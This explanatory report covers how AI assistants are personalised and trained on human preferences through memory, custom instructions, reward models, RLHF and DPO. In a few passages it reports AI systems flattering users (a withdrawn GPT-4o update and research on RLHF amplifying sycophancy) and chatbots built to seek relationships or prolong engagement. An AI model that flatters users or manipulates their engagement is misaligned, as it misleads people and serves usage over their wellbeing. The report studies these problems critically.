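# Tailoring AI products to human preferences by 2027: preference-based fine-tuning and personalisation

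## How an AI assistant is trained and where preferences enter

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a language model with a product built around it. Tailoring the product to human preferences means changing its answers to suit the people who use it. Companies do part of this by training one model for all users on judgements pooled from many people. The rest is personalisation, which adapts the answers to each user. "By 2027" in the title means that this report covers the state of knowledge at the start of 2027 and products as they stood in late 2026.

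### From raw text to an assistant

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) puts their count in the billions.

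AI assistants are trained in stages, which *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjusts its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it may continue a question with more questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer therefore trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, chosen or written by people, that pair a request with a good reply. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, each reply receives a score, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of reply that score well. Code can be scored by running it, while the score for advice or conversation usually comes from people's judgements about which of two replies is better, which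 a second model turns into a number.

The model's weights are normally fixed by the time somebody opens the app. The context, which is all the text the model receives as input, changes from one conversation to the next. It includes the latest message, the conversation so far and any attached documents. Its maximum length is limited, and *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a paper from Google, gives the limit as one million tokens for the Gemini 3 models. The context usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that runs the product. Users do not normally see it.

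### Three places for a preference

Suppose Marta and Owen ask the same assistant, in the same words, how to prepare for a job interview. Marta wants three blunt tips. Owen has not had an interview in fifteen years and wants a patient walk-through with reasons. If the model's weights and the context are the same for both, any given reply is as likely for Marta as for Owen, and any difference between their answers is due to chance. Their preferences can affect the answers only through the weights all users share, extra weights specific to one user, or text in the context.

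Take the shared weights first. The company collects judgements from many people and trains one model on all of them, a procedure with the name pooled fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues write its target as an average:

π_s(y | c, h) = E_u [ π_p(y | u, c, h) ]

The symbol π stands for a policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. On the right, π_p is the policy that would suit one user *u*, given the conversation *c* and values *h*, such as honesty, that apply to everybody. E_u is the average over users, and π_s on the left is the single policy that results. If seven in ten users are like Owen, three in ten are like Marta, and only two replies are possible, the averaged policy gives the walk-through a probability of 0.7 and the three tips 0.3, whoever is asking. Marta, who prefers the tips, gets them three times in ten. In practice this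 may happen less often, because Guan and colleagues also observe that this kind of training makes a model's behaviour more uniform. Averaging does no harm when all users want the same reply.

OpenAI has described this route in its own product. In 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, because the update made the assistant too flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals that shape the model's behaviour, and says that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

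A company could instead give Marta and Owen different weights. Keeping a copy of the model for each user would cost far too much, as Guan and colleagues note. Researchers mostly leave the shared weights unchanged and use adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that amount to less than one per cent of the model. The company would train one adapter on Marta's past messages or ratings and another on Owen's. When Marta asks about the interview, the server loads the shared model with her adapter, and the reply is short even though no text in the context mentions short replies. Liu and colleagues describe several variants, including one that learns a single vector (a list of numbers) for each user and feeds it in ahead of the question. Although this vector is part of the input, it belongs with the adapters because it consists of learned numbers that nobody can read.

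Storing an adapter for each user takes far less space than storing a full model for each, but the total is still large. An adapter one thousandth the size of a model with 100 billion weights holds 100 million numbers. At two bytes per number, adapters for 500 million users would take up 100 petabytes, and training them would be an additional expense. Each person also provides little data to train on. Guan and colleagues warn that the adapter may fit the quirks of a few examples, and that the model may lose general abilities in the process.

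The remaining option is to leave all the weights alone and put text about the user into the context. Liu and colleagues express it as

y = f(q ⊕ φ(C_u))

where *q* is the question, *C_u* is everything the system has stored about the user, φ is whatever selects or summarises the relevant part, ⊕ joins that part to the question, and *f* is the model. In Marta's case the added text might be "prefers short, direct answers, three points at most". In Owen's it might be "likes to go step by step and to hear the reason for each step". One model then produces two different answers. Marta could get the same effect by typing the line into the question, and the product saves the trouble of doing so every time.

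A line about the user, such as a preference for three points at most, works only because of the earlier training. A model fresh from pre-training has no particular tendency to follow such a line until supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning train it to do so. The shared weights therefore determine the answer when the system has no information about the user, and how far a line about the user changes the answer when it does.

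### What the main assistants offer

By late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users write standing instructions. ChatGPT calls these custom instructions, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* state that the limit for paying users rose in July 2026 from 1,500 characters to 5,000, or roughly 800 English words. Changes affect only later conversations, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*. Claude has instructions for the whole account and separate ones for each project (a workspace with its own chats). Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* suggests using them for preferred methods, common terms and general communication preferences. Gemini's custom instructions are part of a set of features that Google calls Personal Intelligence.

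Ready-made personalities are a quicker way to set the tone. ChatGPT offers a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, argued for such presets in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* in November 2025, writing that one default clearly cannot meet everyone's needs. Marta would probably choose Efficient and Owen Friendly. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* states that the setting changes only how ChatGPT communicates, but its sample answers differ in advice as well as tone. Asked for quick advice before a big presentation, the Efficient version recommends choosing one core message and repeating it in the opening, body and closing, while the Friendly version recommends two slow breaths and eye contact with a friendly face. Some of the difference may be chance, since a model can give different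 advice on two runs with identical settings, but users cannot assume that changing the tone leaves the content unchanged.

According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, the company is removing Claude's Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets, along with the menu that held them. Users' custom styles become skills, which they turn on by typing a command. Users who prefer not to use skills can describe the same tone in their account-wide instructions.

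With memory, the user doesn't have to write anything down. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps, depending on the plan and region. The feature began in April 2024 as a list of facts, most of which users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to save. Since June 2026 it has relied on a more capable version of a background process that goes through past chats and keeps a summary up to date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* is named after this process. If Owen has asked for slower explanations in several earlier chats, the interview answer may be slower even if he hasn't set anything.

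Claude's memory consists of short files arranged by topic, which the user can open, correct or delete. It is on by default for individual accounts. Claude adds to the files during a chat, whereas an earlier version of the memory feature wrote summaries afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that the chat product and Cowork, in which Claude carries out longer tasks, now use the same files. Claude leaves health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of the files unless the user opts in.

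Connected apps take personalisation furthest, because they give the assistant material that the user never wrote for it. Google's *Personal Intelligence* lists Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube as sources for Gemini. The feature is an optional beta for adults with personal accounts, and Google does not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. ChatGPT also connects to Gmail and, since October 2026, to iCloud Mail and Calendar. Users in the United States can link medical records and bank accounts as well. If Marta connected her mailbox, the assistant could tailor its three tips to the actual employer and date.

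Custom GPTs, an older form of tailoring, are versions of ChatGPT that a user or firm sets up for a particular purpose. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a plan to retire them in favour of plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connected apps. Users can temporarily do without personalisation. A temporary chat in ChatGPT ignores memory and custom instructions unless the user chooses otherwise at the start, and Claude's incognito chats are not added to its memory.

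### Deployed personalisation runs mostly through context

All of these features appear to work by putting text, or other material such as photos, into the context. In the most explicit account, Google's Venkatachary explains that one person's emails and photos often exceed the million-token limit by orders of magnitude, so the system searches them for material relevant to the question and packs the results into the model's "working memory". For a request about restaurants near a hotel, it would look up the hotel booking, the flight's arrival time and earlier restaurant reservations. OpenAI says its background process is meant to supply conversations with fresh and relevant context. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude searches past chats using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and adds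 them to the model's input. Ars Technica reported in *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1’s eight new personalities* that each personality places different instructions in the system prompt.

The features also behave as if personalisation works through text in the model's context rather than changes to its weights. A correction to one of Claude's memory files takes effect in the next conversation, without retraining. An experimental Anthropic feature lets users export memories to another company's assistant or import them from it. Text can be transferred this way, but an adapter trained to fit one model's weights would be useless with another's. In ChatGPT, a saved memory that the user wants serious replies can override a playful personality, as one would expect if the two were conflicting instructions in the same context.

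None of the three companies describes a consumer feature that trains weights for a single user. This is only weak evidence that no such feature exists, since companies do not publish everything about their systems and could easily run a small experiment with adapters without announcing it. But the features people can switch on in late 2026 can be explained, from documentation or reporting, without such weights. Most personalisation today happens through context, and adapters remain largely a research method.

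What one user writes can still affect the weights that everyone shares. OpenAI may train on the chats and remembered details of personal accounts if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Venkatachary writes that Google trains Gemini on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to answer those prompts, but not directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. Marta's request for three blunt tips can therefore appear in full as a line in her own context and also have a very small effect on the next model that Owen uses, as one training example among a great many.

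## What counts as a preference

Suppose Marta has set her AI assistant to give short answers. When it offers her two replies side by side, she picks the longer one, and on most evenings she keeps chatting well after she meant to stop. A company could treat any of these as a sign of what she prefers, and would build a different product depending on which sign it followed.

### Four kinds of preference

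A stated preference is what a person says they want, in words, ratings or settings, such as Marta's request for short answers. A comparative judgement is a choice of the best response from two or more, and most preference training starts from these judgements. A revealed preference, a term from economics, is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, such as when they return to an app, continue a chat or accept a suggestion. A considered preference is what the person would want on reflection, with the relevant information. Companies can't record considered preferences directly, so they have to estimate them from the other evidence or ask people again later, when they know more.

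Part of the confusion comes from the word "preference". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that it can mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, a liking for it, or an overall judgement that it is better. Someone who books a dental appointment chooses it and judges it better than staying at home, but does not like it.

Suppose a student asks an assistant for the answers to tonight's physics problems, copies them out and comes back the next day for more. The student's stated and revealed preferences are both for answers. But at the start of term the student might have said they wanted to understand physics, and their considered preference is probably for hints. However, a student who already knows the method and has three other assignments due might still want the answers after careful thought.

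A novelist asks for brutal criticism of a chapter, gets it, and gives the reply a thumbs-down. The novelist may have liked the idea of blunt criticism more than the experience, or the criticism may have been wrong. A company that sees only the thumbs-down cannot tell which. If it trains on many such ratings, the model may become gentler even with people who ask for blunt criticism. The novelist's opinion a week later, after revising the chapter, would be better evidence.

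A paid rater with two hundred comparisons to finish may pick the longer answer without reading either. The company then has a comparative judgement, but it reflects at most the rater's preference for finishing early, and is not evidence of whether anybody would prefer what the longer answer says.

Finally, a person may talk to a chatbot every night and wish they did not. That regret may not be their considered preference, because people can regret things without good reason, for instance when a harmless habit embarrasses them. Wanting to return does not prove enjoyment either. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, with some versions built to seek a relationship and others to avoid one. Participants rated the relationship-seeking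 versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. They also grew sadder about conversations ending, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access, and more so with the relationship-seeking versions. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. The trial shows that attachment can grow while enjoyment fades, but not that people return against their own wishes, because the researchers set the schedule.

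### An argument for training on choices

The case for preference training, put as simply as possible, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People's choices show what they prefer.
2. Getting what they prefer is good for them.
3. So training a product towards people's choices makes it good for its users.

Much of the appeal is that no company has to decide what is good for millions of strangers. Some evidence also suggests that choices are informative. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then make 13 new choices themselves. An agent given only a person's earlier choices predicted 74 per cent of the new ones, compared with 71 per cent for an agent given only the written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match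 the instructions. Choices worked better for about half of the participants and instructions for a quarter, but people were hardly better than chance at picking the agent that predicted them best.

This experiment measured its results against further choices, so it cannot show that any of those choices were good for the people who made them. Lotteries with printed odds are also an easy case, because people can see what they are choosing. If someone picks a confident but false answer about a tax deadline, the choice shows a preference for the correct answer they thought they were getting.

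One reply to this lack of information is to aim at informed preferences, meaning what people would choose if they knew the facts. Companies can get closer to informed preferences by giving raters sources and time to check them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. The approach also weakens the premise it is meant to defend, because the company then estimates what people would choose instead of relying on what they did choose.

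Another reply is that mistakes average out. The usual mathematical model of choice allows for error by making the probability of a choice *c* depend on its expected value to the chooser:

P(c) ∝ exp(k · E[U(c)])

*U* is how much the person values the outcome, E is the average over what might happen, and *k* is how reliably the person chooses. If two replies differ in value by one unit and *k* is 1, the person picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time. With enough judgements, random errors average out and the better reply is chosen more often, but collecting more judgements does not remove a consistent bias. If hurried raters favour length, another ten thousand judgements from them will only make the company more confident that length is good.

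Researchers cannot distinguish errors from preferences by observing behaviour alone. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, the same actions could come from someone pursuing their preferences or someone systematically acting against them, unless the researcher assumes something about how people err. They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which gives more weight to choices made after longer thought. Even with this assumption, choices don't show why people made them. If Marta wants short answers because she reads them on her phone between meetings, a company that knows only her choices cannot tell what she would want at her desk.

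### How more use can mean less benefit

People also want different things at different moments. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this objection in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They begin with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, but the guest may want it taken away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been the right thing to do.

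Kleinberg and colleagues model a person scrolling through a feed as two selves, one reflective and one impulsive. The reflective self decides whether to open the feed. For each item, it gets an average value *v* and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The item appeals to it with probability *p*, in which case the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

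A visit then has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the person gains v − W from each. After that the person would rather leave, but stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps reacting, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average and costs *W* each time. The expected number of items *T* and the expected net benefit *S* are therefore:

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

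E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the person does not open the feed, and both numbers are zero. Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let the company make its content steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |

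Visits double in length while the benefit falls from 5 to 0. Then the person quits, and the company has no warning because its engagement figures had only gone up until then.

Now suppose the company leaves *p* at zero and makes its content interesting for longer, raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.9. Visits again last ten items, but the net benefit is now 10. The company cannot tell from the length of visits alone which of the two changes it has made, and real changes are likely to mix them. If moreish content is also more valuable, say v = 2 + p, the net benefit at first rises with engagement, to about 6.5 when *p* is 0.55. It then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9 and visits last more than 14 items.

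The company in this model wants its users to be happy and fails them only because it assumes that what they do shows what they prefer. A chatbot that ended every reply with a tempting question could fail users in the same way.

Two assumptions limit what the model shows. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's wishes as the person's actual preferences, but not everyone will agree that an unplanned hour of conversation is a loss. They also assume that the reflective self decides whether to open the feed, so in this model a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long one. The basic model therefore doesn't cover someone who returns to a chatbot every night and regrets it each time.

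### Evidence from feeds and chatbots

Social media companies have ranked posts by predicted engagement for years, so their feeds are a natural place to compare revealed with stated preferences. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues made this comparison on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user questions about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

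Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Users said they preferred its tweets only slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). They liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the ranked feed's political tweets were also much angrier. The study shows that people can spend longer with a feed even when they say they want its political posts less. It does not show that engagement ranking gives people a worse feed in general, because the effects on stated preference are small and the overall one favours the ranked feed. The participants were crowd workers, younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

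As a remedy, Milli and colleagues also tried a feed made up of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. People may say they want such a feed and still, on reflection, want to hear what their opponents think.

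A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values they reported in a questionnaire. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, while posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to clash with them. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the clash showed up when people replied to posts. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions but seemed to carry extra weight in the ranking.

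People may still want to see posts that clash with their values, so this evidence is less direct than asking them about each post. But it suggests that what a company infers from behaviour depends on which behaviour it counts. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in response to the study that the ranking no longer favoured replies in general. He said that giving much more weight to likely replies to friends' posts had cut rage-bait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, a company can repair some of the damage while still using behavioural data.

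For chatbots, the closest comparison is *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, in which Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from 2023. In PRISM, 1,396 people first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same request and found that length had the strongest association with ratings, though the survey had not asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher out of 100, compared with 3.7 points for the same increase in a measure of relevance to the request.

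Part of this apparent gap between what people say and what they reward may come from how the researchers measured the qualities. People who cared more about a quality did not reliably reward it more when the researchers measured it using features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for factuality. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants thought had that quality. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave length less weight in later ratings.

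The association with length also doesn't prove that raters were careless. Half of the responses had 57 words or fewer, and at that size a longer answer may well contain something useful that a shorter one leaves out. Behaviour during a chat is another signal. In Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026), which re-recruited some of the same people, it often favoured a different model from the one they rated highest.

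### Whether getting what you prefer is good for you

If a company knew what each user preferred, satisfying those preferences would be good for the user in many everyday tasks. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow settings such as grocery shopping or travel planning, where people can usually say how they weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. They contrast these with choices such as whether to stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a secure life without political freedom. A person facing such a choice may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. A system that gives every response a single score has to rank one answer above the other or score them equally, but the person may need help thinking the choice through.

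A deeper problem is that a product can shape its users' preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based on satisfying preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets their agreement by changing what they want. There is some evidence for this worry outside chatbots. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in which switching users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed raised engagement and also shifted their political opinions.

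A defender of preference training can answer that teachers, friends and books also change what people want, and that nobody ignores the resulting preferences for that reason. That seems right, but the defender then needs a way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no obvious way to do this. One could ask whether people would keep a preference after learning how they came to have it. This would catch some manipulation, but a person whose tastes have fully adapted to a product may still say yes.

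The argument could be sound and still ignore the interests of third parties, because it concludes only that the product is good for its users. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that helps doctors take clinical notes. The doctor can rate the model, but the patient, who is also affected by any mistake in the notes, may never see the model.

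Many users care about other people, so their own preferences already include some concern for patients or strangers. This helps a little, but a company cannot count on it when users gain at somebody else's expense. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, and adding up their answers may correctly measure their enjoyment, but it leaves out the writers. One remedy they discuss is to give copyright holders a veto.

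Their main proposal keeps much of the training but no longer justifies it as a way to satisfy preferences. They observe that when a company asks raters which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless, the raters are usually judging how well each reply meets a standard, not reporting what they want for themselves. The company can use these judgements as evidence of what a good assistant would do. On this view, a good assistant does not assume it knows what a user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, puts the user's deeper values before a passing request where the two conflict, and takes other people's interests into account. It might ask the physics student whether hints would be more useful tonight, and it would give the novelist honest criticism even if that tends to get a thumbs-down.

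Asking raters to judge replies against an agreed standard answers several of the objections, since it no longer matters whether the rater would personally enjoy the reply. But somebody has to choose the standard and the people who apply it, a decision that preference training seemed to avoid. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters do not notice certain kinds of discrimination, a model trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. They want the people affected to negotiate the standards, which is much harder than collecting clicks. The proposal works best when raters have a clear question and read the replies before answering it. A user who taps a thumbs-up or opens the app again the next evening is not judging the assistant against an agreed standard, and the company still has to work out what the tap or the visit means.

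## Training a model on people's comparisons: reward models, RLHF and DPO

A comparison is easier to interpret than a thumbs-up or a return visit, because the rater sees two replies to the same request and says which is better. Preference-based fine-tuning uses thousands of these comparisons to change a model's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then fine-tunes the model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same result without a separate reward model.

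### Collecting the comparisons

Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked which showed better behaviour. The contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. The program needed thousands of hours of play for training, more than people could watch, so the researchers fitted a reward model to the answers and used it to score the rest. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the program's interactions. About an hour of one person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a scoring rule by hand.

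Five years later OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that could continue text but often failed to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then rank the resulting model's replies to some 33,000 prompts. The contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, which saved effort because a ranking of four contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36.

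Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to infer from the text what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences could be wrong. When aims conflicted, they put helpfulness to the user first during training, but asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, a developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

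P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here *r_A* and *r_B* are the scores of the two replies. This is the model of error-prone choice from the previous section, with two options and *k* set to 1. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73 per cent chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

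The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same request. Adding five points to every reply's score changes none of them, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of the alternatives. For the same reason, comparisons within each request cannot show whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good tax answer.

The developer finds the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose ten raters compare two answers to the interview question, and seven choose Owen's patient walk-through over Marta's three blunt tips. In practice, developers minimise a loss, which for each comparison is

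loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where *r_w* is the score of the chosen reply, *r_l* the score of the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry formula written as a function of the gap. If the two replies have equal scores, the average loss over the ten raters is 0.693. If the walk-through is ahead by 2, the loss is 0.727, because the three raters who chose the tips now count as very surprising. The loss is lowest, at 0.611, when the gap is about 0.85, which predicts a win rate of exactly 70 per cent.

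The reward model must score new replies as the policy writes them, so it is itself a language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned assistant with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It takes in a request and a reply, and training adjusts its weights to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. If training works, the model learns general features of the replies that raters choose and can score replies nobody has judged.

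### What the scores assume

Bradley–Terry puts all raters on one scale, so it can't distinguish ten people who each pick the walk-through seven times in ten from a group in which seven people always pick it and three never do. Both groups produce the same score gap of 0.85, but only the second would benefit from two different assistants, a problem covered in a later section.

The model also assumes that choices are consistent. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, each gap in score is about 1, so A scores about 2 more than C and should beat it 88 per cent of the time. Real raters may pick A over B because it is more accurate, B over C because it is shorter, and C over A because it is friendlier. If each wins by the same margin, the best-fitting scores are all equal, as if the raters had no preference. Raters also make careless mistakes. Under Bradley–Terry,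 these nearly vanish when one reply is far better, but in practice people still sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10 per cent of answers were random, which limited the predicted win rate to 95 per cent, however large the gap.

Finally, a developer who treats the reward model's score as a measure of quality assumes that raters choose the better reply. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) contrasts reward models with rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. A checkable reward favours bad answers only if someone specified the check wrongly, but a reward model may favour them even when it has learned exactly what it was meant to learn, because its scores reflect what raters preferred, including their mistakes.

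### Training the policy

With a reward model in place, the developer trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where *x* is a request, *y* a reply, π the policy in training and π_ref the model it started from. The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures that movement: for each reply the policy produces, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average the results. It is zero if nothing has changed. The strength β is the price of each unit of movement, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began.

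The penalty is there because the reward model learned mostly from the starting model's replies, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

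Each reply's starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) is the total that makes the results add up to 1. Take three possible answers to the interview question, with rounder scores than before: a pep talk scoring 0, three tips scoring 1 and a walk-through scoring 2. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If β is 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing by their total, 2.79, gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Other values of β give other policies:

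| | Score | Starting model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pep talk | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Three tips | 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Walk-through | 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average score | | 0.70 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

The three tips become slightly more likely under a strong penalty and much less likely under a weak one, although their score never changes. They score higher than the pep talk but lower than the walk-through, and a weak penalty favours the highest-scoring reply. The formula also keeps any reply with a starting probability of zero at zero, so at the optimum, preference training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

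Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real model, because there are too many possible replies, so developers approximate the optimum with reinforcement learning. The policy generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts from that score β times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's new probability to its old one. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the weights in small steps, so that replies that score better than expected become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage. Their policy got worse at some standard language tasks, such as translation from French, and they limited the damage by mixing pre-training text into the updates.

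A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which does not change the policy's weights. The program draws N replies to the same request and shows the user the one with the highest score. This takes N times as much computation for each answer, but researchers like it because they can increase N one step at a time and observe the effect.

### DPO: the same optimum without a reward model

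RLHF requires the developer to train several models and to generate new replies throughout training, which is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this by solving the formula for the optimum for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Read in this direction, the formula says which rewards a given policy would be optimal for. The term with Z(x) is still impossible to calculate, but it is the same for every reply to a request, and Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two replies. When one reward is subtracted from the other, Z(x) cancels. What remains can go straight into the reward model's loss:

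loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

Here *y_w* is the reply the rater chose and *y_l* is the one they rejected. The reward model no longer appears, so the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the chosen reply is 1.65 times as likely as under the starting model (a log-ratio of +0.5) and the rejected reply is 0.61 times as likely (a log-ratio of −0.5). The difference between the log-ratios is 1, and multiplying by β gives 0.1. Since σ(0.1) is 0.525, the policy in effect predicts that the rater will pick the chosen reply 52.5 per cent of the time. The loss is 0.644, down from 0.693 at the start.

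The next update makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. Its strength is β times the probability assigned to the rejected reply winning, here 0.1 × 0.475, or 0.0475. If the update moves the log-ratios to +0.6 and −0.6, the chosen reply's predicted win rate rises to 53.0 per cent and the loss falls to 0.635. The update is stronger for pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round and almost zero for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

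With β at 0.1, a predicted win rate of 73 per cent requires a difference in log-ratios of 10, which means that the chosen reply has become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one. Small changes to each token can produce this large ratio, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In a reply of 200 tokens, making each token about 5 per cent more likely is enough.

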